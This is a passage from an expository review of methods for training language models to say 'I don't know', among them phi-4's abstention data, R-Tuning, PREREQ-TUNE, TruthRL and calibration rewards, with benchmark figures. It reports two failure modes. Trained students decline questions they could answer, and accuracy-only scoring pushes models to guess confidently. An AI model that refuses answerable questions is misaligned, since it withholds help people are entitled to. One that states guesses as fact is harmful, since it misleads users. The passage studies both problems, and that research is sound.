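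Wee and Baghdadi also describe the opposite mismatch, which Goldberg had warned about, where a less informed teacher trains the student to withhold answers it knows. Their experiment provides little evidence about this case, since the 13B model was the better informed of the two on most subjects.

### Microsoft's recipe for phi-4

A developer can use a strong teacher to write refusals without letting it determine which questions get them. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes how Microsoft did this for phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model whose teacher was OpenAI's GPT-4o. Phi-4 beats GPT-4o on competition mathematics and on graduate-level science questions, where it scores 56.1 percent against 50.6. But GPT-4o scores 39.4 on SimpleQA and phi-4 scores 3.0. That benchmark tests obscure facts, mostly from Wikipedia, such as how many more votes Freeman Freeman-Thomas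 won than George Sandys in the 1906 Bodmin by-election. The teacher therefore knows far more facts than the student, and imitation should do the most harm when there is such a gap.

Without measures to reduce hallucination, phi-4 almost never said it did not know. Asked for the 297th highest ranked tennis player, it would make up a plausible answer. Abdin and colleagues compare this to improvised comedy, in which a performer accepts whatever a partner suggests and builds on it.

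Phi-4's developers started from trivia questions such as those in TriviaQA and ran phi-4 on each one several times to estimate how often it answered correctly. GPT-4o then wrote a correct answer and a refusal for each question. For the refusal, the developers told GPT-4o that it might well know the answer but should imagine being a model that didn't. That model could not look anything up, but it could offer related information that it did know. Phi-4's estimated accuracy on the question determined which of the two responses to use.

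GPT-4o also turned each question into an invented one that nobody could answer. For example, "When did Amelia Earhart cross the Atlantic Ocean?" might become "When did Edgar Greenwood cross the Atlantic Ocean?" The prompt asked for serious-sounding questions with real countries and no joke names, and asked GPT-4o to rate the quality of each from 1 to 5. The answer to every invented question was a refusal.

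Refusing an invented question is right whatever the student knows, so nobody needs to test the student first. An invented question can also differ from a real one by a single name, which pushes the student to base its refusal on the name rather than the type of question. The student could still learn to spot something artificial about the invented names. *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark of concepts that don't exist, reduces this worry because it found that a model's behavior on invented concepts reliably predicts its behavior on rare real ones. This finding is about testing rather than training, but it suggests that models treat invented and rare real concepts in much the same way.

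Microsoft used the material in two kinds of training. One was ordinary fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs. The other was *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. With *p* for the model's probability of a response and *p*₀ for its probability before this stage, the standard DPO loss for one pair is

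−ln σ( β [ ln( *p*(preferred)/*p*₀(preferred) ) − ln( *p*(rejected)/*p*₀(rejected) ) ] ),

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. The table shows what each type of question contributed.

| Question | Fine-tuning answer | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| phi-4 is always right | Correct answer | Correct answer over refusal |
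| Usually right, sometimes wrong | Correct answer | Correct answer over refusal, and refusal over wrong answer |
| Usually wrong, sometimes right | Refusal | Correct answer over refusal, and refusal over wrong answer |
| Always wrong | Refusal | Refusal over wrong answer |
| Invented | Refusal | None described |

Preference pairs can rank a correct answer above a refusal and a refusal above a wrong answer. A single training answer can't express this ranking, so when the student only partly knows a fact, fine-tuning must train it either to answer or to refuse.

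The researchers used only the first five tokens of each response in these pairs. They argue elsewhere in the report that comparing two texts token by token means little once the texts diverge, so the useful signal is in the first tokens after that point. In an answer to a trivia question, the choice between "It opened in" and "I'm not sure" comes at the start.

Abstention data made up a small part of the DPO pairs. In the first round, 3,000 of about 250,000 pairs concerned unknown facts or safety, and in the second round, about 44,000 of 842,000 did.

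### Why phi-4's score fell

During this training, phi-4 left more and more SimpleQA questions unattempted, as Microsoft intended, and its score on the benchmark fell. The base model had scored higher than Qwen 2.5, a competing model of the same size, which scored 5.4. Phi-4 scored 3.7 after fine-tuning, 2.9 after the first round of DPO, and 3.0 at the end.

The score is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of two numbers, the share of all questions the model gets right and the share of its attempts that are right. If *c* is the share of all questions answered correctly and *a* the share attempted, this works out to

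F1 = 2*c* / (1 + *a*).

Abdin and colleagues give the example of a model that always guesses and gets 6 percent of questions right and 94 percent wrong, for an F1 of 0.12/2, or 6 percent. If training makes it decline 94 percent of the questions, and it gets 3 percent right and 3 percent wrong, its F1 falls to 0.06/1.06, or about 5.7 percent, even though it makes 91 fewer false statements per hundred questions.

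Even if a model stops attempting nearly every question, the formula's denominator only shrinks from 2 to 1, so refusing can at most double the score. Another guess raises F1 whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 6 percent, even a guess with a 4 percent chance of being right raises the score. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones would instead give the first model in the example −88 and the second 0.

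F1 is a bad measure here, but the fall in phi-4's score does show that the model gets fewer questions right after training. Whatever share of questions the final model attempts, an F1 of 3.0 means it gets at most 3 percent of all questions right. The base model attempted nearly everything, so its F1 of more than 5.4 means it got more than about 5.4 percent right. Training to refuse seems to have removed at least two fifths of phi-4's few correct answers. Some were probably lucky guesses, as Abdin and colleagues say, and losing those does no harm. They don't report how often the final model declines easier questions that it could have answered. They also don't include a version of phi-4 trained without the abstention data, so other parts of the training may have contributed to the change.

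### Earlier forms of the method

Before phi-4, *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) had already used the student's own answers to label training questions. It compared each answer with the reference and sorted the questions into certain and uncertain ones. In its main version, the training text kept the reference answer for both groups and added a closing statement that the model was sure or unsure. The student therefore learned to attach a warning, but it was still trained to write answers it did not know, which Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest is best avoided.

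*Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) used refusals and, more usefully, measured both kinds of mistake about when to decline. A model's *prudence* is the share of unknown questions it declines, and its *over-conservativeness* is the share of known questions it declines. The overall honesty score is the average of prudence and one minus over-conservativeness. Suppose the student in the 100-question example declines 54 of the 60 questions it doesn't know and 6 of the 40 it does. Its prudence is 90 percent, its over-conservativeness 15 percent and its honesty score 87.5 percent. A model that declines every question scores 50 percent, as does one that declines none.

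*Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) lists several later variations. Some researchers replaced fine-tuning with DPO, as Microsoft did in part. Others added a rejection token to the model's vocabulary and changed the loss so that probability moves to this token when the model is uncertain. In the theater example, some of the probability spread over 1911, 1923 and 1908 would move to the rejection token, and a program could use that token's probability to measure the student's doubt. Reinforcement learning can also teach abstention, with rewards like those in *Honesty over Accuracy*.

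### Results from 2025 and 2026

Abstention is easier to teach when the facts are in the prompt. In *Winning Big with Small Models*, Lewis, White and colleagues (2025) trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to answer questions about a Samsung television from passages of its manual. One version learned from 416 questions and answers that Llama wrote and GPT-4o corrected. Another also learned from 100 examples in which the right reply was to say "I don't know" while showing that the model had understood the question. Three raters judged the answers to 100 questions. Half came from a set that included questions from shopping sites and forums, many of which the manual doesn't answer.

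| Model | Hallucinated | Correctly said "I don't know" | Good answers in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no fine-tuning | 13 | 24 | 75 |
| Fine-tuned on data from GPT-4o | 9 | 22 | 78 |
| Fine-tuned on its own data | 7 | 26 | 82 |
| Its own data and 100 "I don't know" examples | 6 | 31 | 91 |
| GPT-4o, no fine-tuning | 9 | 29 | 88 |

The version with the extra examples never said "I don't know" when the passage held the answer. Its lead over the untrained model is statistically significant, but its 9-point lead over the version without the extra examples could be chance. Data from GPT-4o, the stronger model, worked no better than the student's own. These results concern faithfulness to a document. Whether the student should refuse depends on a passage that it and the teacher can both read, so developers don't have to find out what the student remembers.

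For questions that a model has to answer from memory, one of the better recent results came without changing the model. Terven and colleagues trained a separate *answer selector* to decide which of Qwen3-14B's answers to let through. Compared with a filter that passes an answer only if the original model's calibrated confidence is high enough, the selector raised average coverage on TriviaQA from 20.2 to 30.9 percent and lowered selective risk from 23.0 to 14.5 percent. Per 100 questions, that is roughly 26 right answers instead of 16, with between 4 and 5 wrong ones in both cases. A partial check by human reviewers supported the result.

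On NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, the selector again beat the filter, but a model that never answered would have scored better than either under the study's scoring rule. Coverage of 30.9 percent on TriviaQA is also low, given that Xi and colleagues found that the same model answered correctly 72.9 percent of the time, though the two studies tested and graded it differently. The system therefore probably withholds many correct answers.

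### Refusing questions the student can answer

*Purging the Gray Zone* names two ways in which abstention training goes wrong, refusing too much and still hallucinating. In Wee and Baghdadi's results, the first problem grew during training. Between the first and fifth epochs, refusals by the student with its own labels rose from 9,644 to 10,484. On net, 249 of the 840 added refusals replaced wrong answers and 591 replaced right ones, more than two right answers lost for each wrong one removed. Selective risk still improved, from 8.6 to 6.1 percent, so a developer who watched only that number would have thought the extra training a success.

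Teaching a student to say it does not know is hardest for facts it half knows. Gekhman and colleagues found that their model could produce 40 percent of the facts in their dataset only some of the time. Suppose each question is labeled with an answer if the student gets it right at least half the time, and with a refusal otherwise. A fact the student gets right 45 percent of the time is then treated like one it has never seen, and a fact it gets right 55 percent of the time like one it always gets right. These two questions look nearly the same to the student but get opposite labels. The student can't learn this boundary exactly, so it declines some questions it knows and guesses at others it doesn't.

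More attempts per question make the labels more accurate but don't remove this band of half-known facts. phi-4's preference pairs handle it better than a hard cutoff does, because they favor the correct answer on any question the student has ever answered correctly. *Purging the Gray Zone* instead chooses training examples according to the model's internal beliefs. This makes sense because Xi and colleagues' probe could estimate from a model's hidden states how likely it was to be right.

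Refusal training may also deprive the student of the examples that helped most in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments if developers replace the answers to partly known questions with "I don't know".

### New topics and long answers

Most tests of abstention data use questions like those in the training set. Wee and Baghdadi took their test questions from the same collection as their training questions, as did Kang and colleagues. The evidence on new topics is mixed. *R-Tuning* reported that the ability to refuse carried over to datasets outside the training domain. However, phi-4 still sometimes invents a biography after a simple change in the form of the question, to "Who is X?", where X is a plausible name.

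phi-4's abstention data contained many invented names, but inside trivia questions that ask for a single fact. A request for a biography has no single answer to get wrong, and in most training data it probably comes before several confident paragraphs. One likely explanation is that the student learned to refuse trivia questions about unfamiliar names, and only partly learned to refuse whenever a name is unfamiliar. Abdin and colleagues describe their data as a remedy for hallucination "in simple settings", which seems a fair description. They expect a search engine to help with the rest but not to eliminate it.

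Long answers cause a different problem, because one refusal replaces the whole answer. Becker and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B could consistently recall about 79 percent of the knowledge claims in answers written by volunteers. If an answer contained ten such claims and the student's gaps were scattered at random, the student would know all ten only about 9 percent of the time. A developer who replaced every answer containing an unknown claim would turn about nine in ten of these answers into refusals. Keeping every answer that was mostly known would train the student to state about two unsupported claims per answer. The 9 percent figure is too low because gaps aren't scattered at random, since a model that knows a person's birthplace probably knows their job too. But developers still have to choose between discarding claims the student knows and training it to state claims it doesn't.

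Training on the opening of an answer, as in phi-4's preference pairs, does not teach a student to express doubt in the middle of one. A useful biography of a minor politician might give the office and party confidently, then say that the year of birth is uncertain. To learn this, the student needs examples in which developers have checked each claim against what the student knows. Microsoft's prompt for refusals took a small step in this direction by inviting GPT-4o to include related information, but GPT-4o could not tell which related facts phi-4 knew.

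### Guessing and knowledge in the models of late 2026

Leading models now differ far more in how often they guess than in how much they know. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, contains 3,000 questions in fields such as law, health, business and software. It measures accuracy, the share of all questions a model gets right, separately from what the firm calls the hallucination rate. This is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. It can be read as a guess rate, since it shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, so the rate means little without the accuracy.

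At the end of October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest guess rate, at 4 percent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68 percent. The benchmark also gives a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. We can use these figures to estimate how each model handled 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Guess rate | Net score |
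|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 59 | 5 | 36 | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum effort | 68 | 22 | 10 | about 69% | 46 |

Fable 5.1 answered about 9 more questions in every hundred correctly than Carbon did, and about 17 more incorrectly. Carbon is the better model if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a right one. If Fable 5.1 had guessed as rarely as Carbon without losing any right answers, it would have made between 3 and 4 mistakes instead of 22, for a net score of about 64.

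OpenAI's models show the same separation between accuracy and guess rate. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on November 17, GPT-6.2 Astra was behind only Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy, but its guess rate was 59 percent at maximum effort. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol had a guess rate of 55 percent. In a September ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest guess rate, at 1 percent, while Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67 percent.

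A small model can therefore learn to decline to answer, and a very knowledgeable one can keep guessing. We would expect this if a model's habit of answering comes from its training data and rewards rather than from how much it knows, although we can't tell from these figures what training produced them. Developers also respond to how benchmarks are scored. Artificial Analysis's overall index gives accuracy a weight of 10 percent and not guessing a weight of 5 percent, so a model that guesses freely loses some of its score, whereas F1 on SimpleQA would barely have penalized it.

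## Keeping unfamiliar facts out of training and scoring the student's own answers

Abstention data keeps the teacher's questions and replaces some of the answers. Developers can also leave unfamiliar material out of the training set, or teach the student the missing facts before it learns to answer. A more drastic change is to stop copying the teacher and train the student on its own answers, either by picking the good ones or by scoring them all with a reward.

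### Examining the base model before fine-tuning

A request to describe photosynthesis in detail has many right answers, so it is harder to test a student on it than on a trivia question with only one. In *Knowledge Verification to Nip Hallucination in the Bud*, Wan, Huang and colleagues (2024) therefore test the base model on the facts behind the answer. They call the method Knowledge Consistent Alignment.

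To prepare the test, GPT-3.5 first judges whether a good answer to the prompt needs outside facts. Prompts that don't need them, which usually include requests to rewrite a supplied text, stay in the training set unchanged. For the others, GPT-3.5 writes a short passage of background knowledge and three multiple-choice questions about it, with four options each. The base model passes if it gives the right option the highest probability on all three questions, which random guessing would achieve once in 64 attempts on average.

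Wan and colleagues compared three ways to handle the prompts the student fails. *Open-book tuning* adds the background passage to the prompt, so the student can read the facts it is learning to state. *Discard tuning* deletes the example. *Refusal tuning* replaces the answer with a statement that the student lacks the facts.

They fine-tuned several base models on 70,000 examples derived from Alpaca. In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of answers that contained a false statement, averaged over four sets of test prompts. The second is the average helpfulness score, from 1 to 10. GPT-4 judged both.

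| Training | Pythia 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66 / 5.6 | 42 / 7.8 | 35 / 8.2 |
| Open-book | 68 / 5.6 | 39 / 7.8 | 33 / 8.4 |
| Discard | 62 / 5.7 | 38 / 7.8 | 34 / 8.3 |
| Refusal | 54 / 2.9 | 37 / 6.6 | 30 / 6.9 |

Deleting the failed examples did not reduce helpfulness, but it lowered the average rate of false answers by only 2 to 4 points. The test sets held between 80 and 300 prompts each, so a difference of a point or two could be due to chance. Pythia, which was pretrained on a much smaller corpus, failed the exam on about 30 percent of the data. With all of those examples removed, it still made false statements in most of its answers.

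The lower hallucination rates for refusal tuning exclude every prompt that the student declined. Pythia declined 63 percent of prompts on average, and the two Llama models about 20 percent. Wan and colleagues found that ordinary students hallucinated much more often on the prompts that the refusal-tuned students declined, so the lower rates could simply result from skipping the hardest prompts. Counting all prompts is more informative. On TruthfulQA, the refusal-tuned Llama 2 7B declined 36 percent of questions and answered 49 percent of the rest falsely. That is 31 false answers per hundred questions, against 64 after ordinary fine-tuning. Its helpfulness on those questions fell from 6.9 to 5.0.

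Open-book tuning made Pythia slightly worse, perhaps because many of its training prompts came with notes that it would not have in use. Picking the right option out of four is easier than recalling a fact, so a student can pass the exam and still be unable to state the fact unaided. GPT-3.5 writes the notes for the prompt, so the exam can also miss a fact that the training answer asserts. Early stopping gives some of the same protection without an exam.

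### Learning the facts and the skill in separate adapters

Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, keep the unfamiliar facts in training but remove the student's reason to guess them. Their method, PREREQ-TUNE, uses two removable LoRA adapters.

The *knowledge adapter* comes first. Developers train it on plain statements of every fact in the training answers, each paraphrased several times so that the model learns the fact rather than the sentence. They then freeze it and train the *skill adapter* on the task itself, such as writing biographies. With θ₀ for the base model's parameters, the skill adapter Δ_skill minimizes the ordinary log loss of the combined model

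θ₀ + Δ_know + Δ_skill.

When a training biography gives a birth year, the combined model can already predict it, so the student can lower its loss without learning to guess. After training, developers remove the knowledge adapter and use θ₀ + Δ_skill.

Liu and colleagues found that this works even when every fact is invented, which allows a stricter exercise. For example, one knowledge adapter might hold only the birth year of a fictitious Avery Linwood, and another only the birthplace. The request for a biography is the same, but the right answer mentions the year in one case and the place in the other. The skill adapter can get both right only by using the facts the model has at that moment. Real people would not work here, because the base model might already contain their birthplaces whichever adapter is attached.

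The researchers compared PREREQ-TUNE with other remedies on Llama-3-8B. The ordinary training answers for biographies and medical topics came from Wikipedia. An automatic tool split each answer into claims and checked each one.

| Training | True claims in biographies | Claims per biography | True claims on medical topics | Short questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 32.7% | 20.8 | 69.9% | 46.4% |
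| Only subjects the model knows | 41.2% | 15.4 | 65.9% | 45.3% |
| The model's own answers | 30.3% | 18.2 | 67.9% | – |
| Own answers ranked by the checker | 31.9% | 19.6 | 69.1% | – |
| Reinforcement learning with Kang and colleagues' reward | 33.2% | 20.9 | 70.0% | – |
| PREREQ-TUNE | 45.3% | 16.0 | 74.4% | 47.9% |

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, PREREQ-TUNE reduced the false claims in each biography the student wrote from about 14 to about 9 and kept the true claims at about 7, but more than half of the claims were still false. Filtering unfamiliar people out of the training data removed almost as many false claims, along with a little true detail, but on medical topics and short questions it did worse than no filtering. PREREQ-TUNE helped only slightly on short questions.

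Two tests support Liu and colleagues' explanation. In the first, they made two new knowledge adapters with conflicting facts, so that a fictitious Mira Telka was an astrophysicist in one and an architect in the other. The skill adapter had not been trained on these people, yet the model's answers matched whichever knowledge adapter was attached about 95 percent of the time. In the second, they checked whether invented facts had leaked into the skill adapter. Without the knowledge adapter, the model correctly answered 4.0 percent of questions about the invented training facts, the same as a model that had never seen them. A model trained directly on those facts answered 58 percent correctly. Direct training on the invented biographies also badly hurt accuracy about real people, with only 15 percent of claims true.

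The method can also teach abstention by leaving a fact out of the knowledge adapter and making "I don't know" the right answer. This worked only slightly better than ordinary abstention labels, lowering the share of known questions that the student wrongly declined from 35.5 to 33.6 percent.

### Training on answers the student wrote

Training a student on its own answers adds no facts it could not already produce, but those answers can contain many false claims, and training on invented biographies reinforces the tendency to invent them. Lin and colleagues, who proposed this version of the method, reported fewer hallucinations, but it did not help in Liu and colleagues' comparison, perhaps because of these false claims. Ranking the student's answers with the fact-checker and training the student to prefer the better ones did not help either.

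The closest comparison of the same student trained on a teacher's answers and on its own comes from Lewis and colleagues' work with a television manual. Raters counted nearly the same number of hallucinations in both versions. An automatic checker found that the manual supported 91.2 percent of the claims from the student trained on GPT-4o's data and 92.1 percent of those from the student trained on its own answers, which wrote answers about 9 percent shorter. GPT-4o had corrected both training sets, so the student's "own" answers were not entirely its own. The manual was also in the prompt, so the test is weak evidence about recall.

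Wei and colleagues provide better evidence for facts that a student has to remember. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and marked the question as unknown if all were wrong. In one method, the student trained on its own reasoning, either an attempt that reached the right answer or, for unknown questions, one that ended in "I don't know". Another method used the same labels but took the right answers from the dataset. The table gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions when the students had no documents to consult, averaged over four benchmarks. The last column gives Llama's accuracy on grade-school mathematics.

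| Training | Llama: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained | Llama: mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original assistant | 32 / 53 / 15 | 23 / 61 / 16 | 83% |
| Dataset's answers to every question | 25 / 75 / 0 | 21 / 79 / 0 | 16% |
| Dataset's answers and "I don't know" | 20 / 34 / 47 | 10 / 11 / 79 | 2% |
| Own answers and "I don't know" | 32 / 57 / 12 | 24 / 48 / 28 | 80% |

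Students trained on their own answers hallucinated far less than students that copied the dataset's answers to every question, and they kept their mathematical ability. But some of the reduction in hallucination came from the "I don't know" labels, and Llama still hallucinated slightly more than it had before this training.

The labeling rule probably explains part of the remaining hallucination. It counted a question as known if even one of the student's 256 attempts was right. A student with a 1 percent chance of guessing the answer on each attempt has about a 92 percent chance of getting it right at least once. The method then trains the student to repeat the lucky guess, along with reasoning that happened to reach the right answer. Requiring the student to be right in, say, half of its attempts would exclude such guesses.

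### The confidence threshold that a reward implies

Imitating selected answers gives the student only examples to follow, while reinforcement learning can also score the student's failures. Goldberg suggested giving a high score to a right answer, a fairly low one to an abstention and a strongly negative one to a wrong answer, but warned that these scores would be hard to get right.

Suppose a right answer earns *r*, an abstention *a* and a wrong answer *w*, with *r* > *a* > *w*. A student whose best answer has a probability *p* of being right can expect *pr* + (1 − *p*)*w* from answering and *a* from abstaining. Answering pays more when

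*p* > (*a* − *w*) / (*r* − *w*).

This threshold is between 0 and 1 for any rewards that follow Goldberg's ranking, so the ranking alone does not determine when a student should abstain. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −0.1, the threshold is about 9 percent, and the student earns more on average by stating a claim that is 90 percent likely to be false than by abstaining. To set a threshold *t* when right answers earn 1 and abstentions 0, developers need to penalize wrong answers by *t*/(1 − *t*).

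| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

In the theater example, the student gives 1911 a probability of 0.5. Under an accuracy reward, the expected reward is 0.5 for answering 1911 and 0 for abstaining. If wrong answers carry a penalty of 1, the expected reward for answering falls to 0, the same as for abstaining. With a penalty of 3, it falls to −1.

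A much smaller penalty is enough to discourage blind guesses. A guess among twenty equally likely years is right 5 percent of the time, so any penalty above 0.053 makes abstaining the better choice. Larger penalties matter for facts the student half knows.

### Rewards for abstaining and for stating confidence

TruthRL, a method by Wei and colleagues, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The training algorithm samples a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and reinforces the answers that come out above zero. An abstention is therefore reinforced whenever the group has more wrong answers than right ones, which is the 50 percent threshold applied to each question. Wei and colleagues write that one right answer in the group is enough to put abstentions below the average, but by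 their formula it isn't if there are two wrong ones. When abstaining earns −1, the same as a wrong answer, the student learns nothing from a group made up of wrong answers and abstentions.

When both models answered from memory, TruthRL eliminated most of their wrong answers and only slightly reduced their right ones. On questions that almost no method could answer even with retrieved documents, its Llama student abstained 84.5 percent of the time and hallucinated on the rest, while models trained only for accuracy hallucinated on nearly all of them.

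These gains depended on the checker, a 70-billion-parameter Llama that compared each answer with the reference. When Wei and colleagues replaced it with a simple rule, the student answered only 3.6 percent of the questions, all incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. A simple rule probably marks many right answers as wrong because of their wording, so the student can expect a better score from abstaining than from answering.

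Training also worked better on the student's recent answers. When the student was given documents, direct preference optimization on a fixed set of pairs left the hallucination rate at 51 percent, compared with 19 percent for TruthRL. Collecting new pairs after each round lowered the rate to 32 percent by the third round, but it rose to 43 percent in the fourth. Rewarding abstention on questions the student had failed before training didn't improve TruthRL. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the student learning during training, which makes the labels from before training wrong.

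Developers can also leave the threshold open and reward the student for stating its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the student write a confidence *q* after its answer and give it the reward

*c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For an answer with probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest at *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*². The student therefore does best by giving its likeliest answer and stating its true chance of being right.

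The squared error is a safer choice here than the log loss. With the log loss, an answer given with an honest 50 percent confidence would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19. A wrong answer given with zero confidence would earn 0, so the student would do better by being wrong on purpose.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining information from two paragraphs, and removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the examples. They tested it on six other benchmarks, two of which measure factual recall. The table gives accuracy and expected calibration error.

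| Reward | Trained task | Six other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% / 0.53 | 53.3% / 0.40 |
| Accuracy only | 63.0% / 0.37 | 53.9% / 0.46 |
| Accuracy and calibration | 62.1% / 0.03 | 56.2% / 0.21 |

With the accuracy reward, the calibration error equals the share of wrong answers, 37 percent on the trained task and 46 percent elsewhere. A model that always claimed to be certain would get the same figures, and this model's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

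In a version for mathematics, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 of its own solutions, to which DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, had added comments about uncertainty. Calibration improved, but accuracy on other subjects fell sharply. They suspect that this short supervised stage caused forgetting. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the same kind of reward and also uses the confidence the model states while reasoning.

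The student still answers every question, as with Zhang and colleagues' success-rate targets, but each application can set its own confidence cutoff.

### Does reinforcement learning cure the problem?

Goldberg argued that in reinforcement learning, made-up answers would score badly in the long run, so the student would learn to rely on what it knows or abstain. This is true only if a wrong answer scores worse than an abstention. Under an accuracy reward, both score zero and a lucky guess scores one, so the student learns to guess, just as it would by imitating a teacher that always answers. Wei and colleagues found that an accuracy reward eliminated abstention in both models, and Damani and colleagues found that one made confidence on new subjects less reliable than the base model's.

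A reward that ranks answers correctly also helps less when the answers are long. Liu and colleagues found that Kang and colleagues' reward barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning when biographies contained about 21 claims. They attribute the difference from the original experiment to length, since the model there wrote only 2.7 claims per biography.

Benchmarks give developers a reason not to reduce guessing, even when they know how. Kalai and colleagues (2025) examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) then measured how this kind of scoring affects a simple remedy. They asked four leading models of late 2025 the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. With the remedy, each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and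 abstained if they didn't. The table gives right and wrong answers per hundred questions, calculated from their scores.

| Model | Ordinary: right / wrong | With the consistency check: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 | 61 / 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 | 42 / 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 | 36 / 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 | 34 / 20 |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who chose models by accuracy would reject it in all four cases.

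Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question. When they told the models that abstaining earned half credit, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1, Grok 4's net score rose from 2 to 22 and GPT-5's from 5 to 18, without further training. These models could evidently hold back some guesses when they had a reason to. They were still overconfident, because when the stated rule was equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9, all four scored below zero without the check and would have done better by never answering. Users rarely state a penalty, as the paper acknowledges, so a model also needs a sensible default.

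### What each remedy needs

The remedies make different demands on a developer.

| Remedy | Access to the student | Checker | Known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams, then filtering or rewriting | Its probabilities for the exam options, once before fine-tuning | None, but a stronger model writes the notes and exams | Not needed if the stronger model's notes are right |
| PREREQ-TUNE | Its parameters, to train separate adapters | None | Not needed, since the facts can be invented |
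| Selected answers by the student | Many samples, once before fine-tuning | Needed to select answers | Needed for factual questions |
| Rewards for right answers and abstentions | Fresh samples throughout training | Needed for every answer | Needed in the experiments here |

A developer who has a published set of teacher answers but no reference answers can still use exams or PREREQ-TUNE. Exams are easier to add to an existing training recipe, but the gains from discarding examples were small. PREREQ-TUNE did better on long answers, but Liu and colleagues tested it on only three narrow tasks and did not use it to train a general assistant.

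Of these remedies, rewards give the best results on questions with short answers when reference answers exist, and they are the only one that adjusts as the student learns. They also need the most complex setup, including a checker for the student's answers. Goldberg expected in 2023 that a language model could check the student's answer by comparing it with a person's, and TruthRL's checker works this way. For biographies, Liu and colleagues' checker looked up each claim in Wikipedia. That works for people who have a Wikipedia page, but a student is most likely to invent facts about people who don't.
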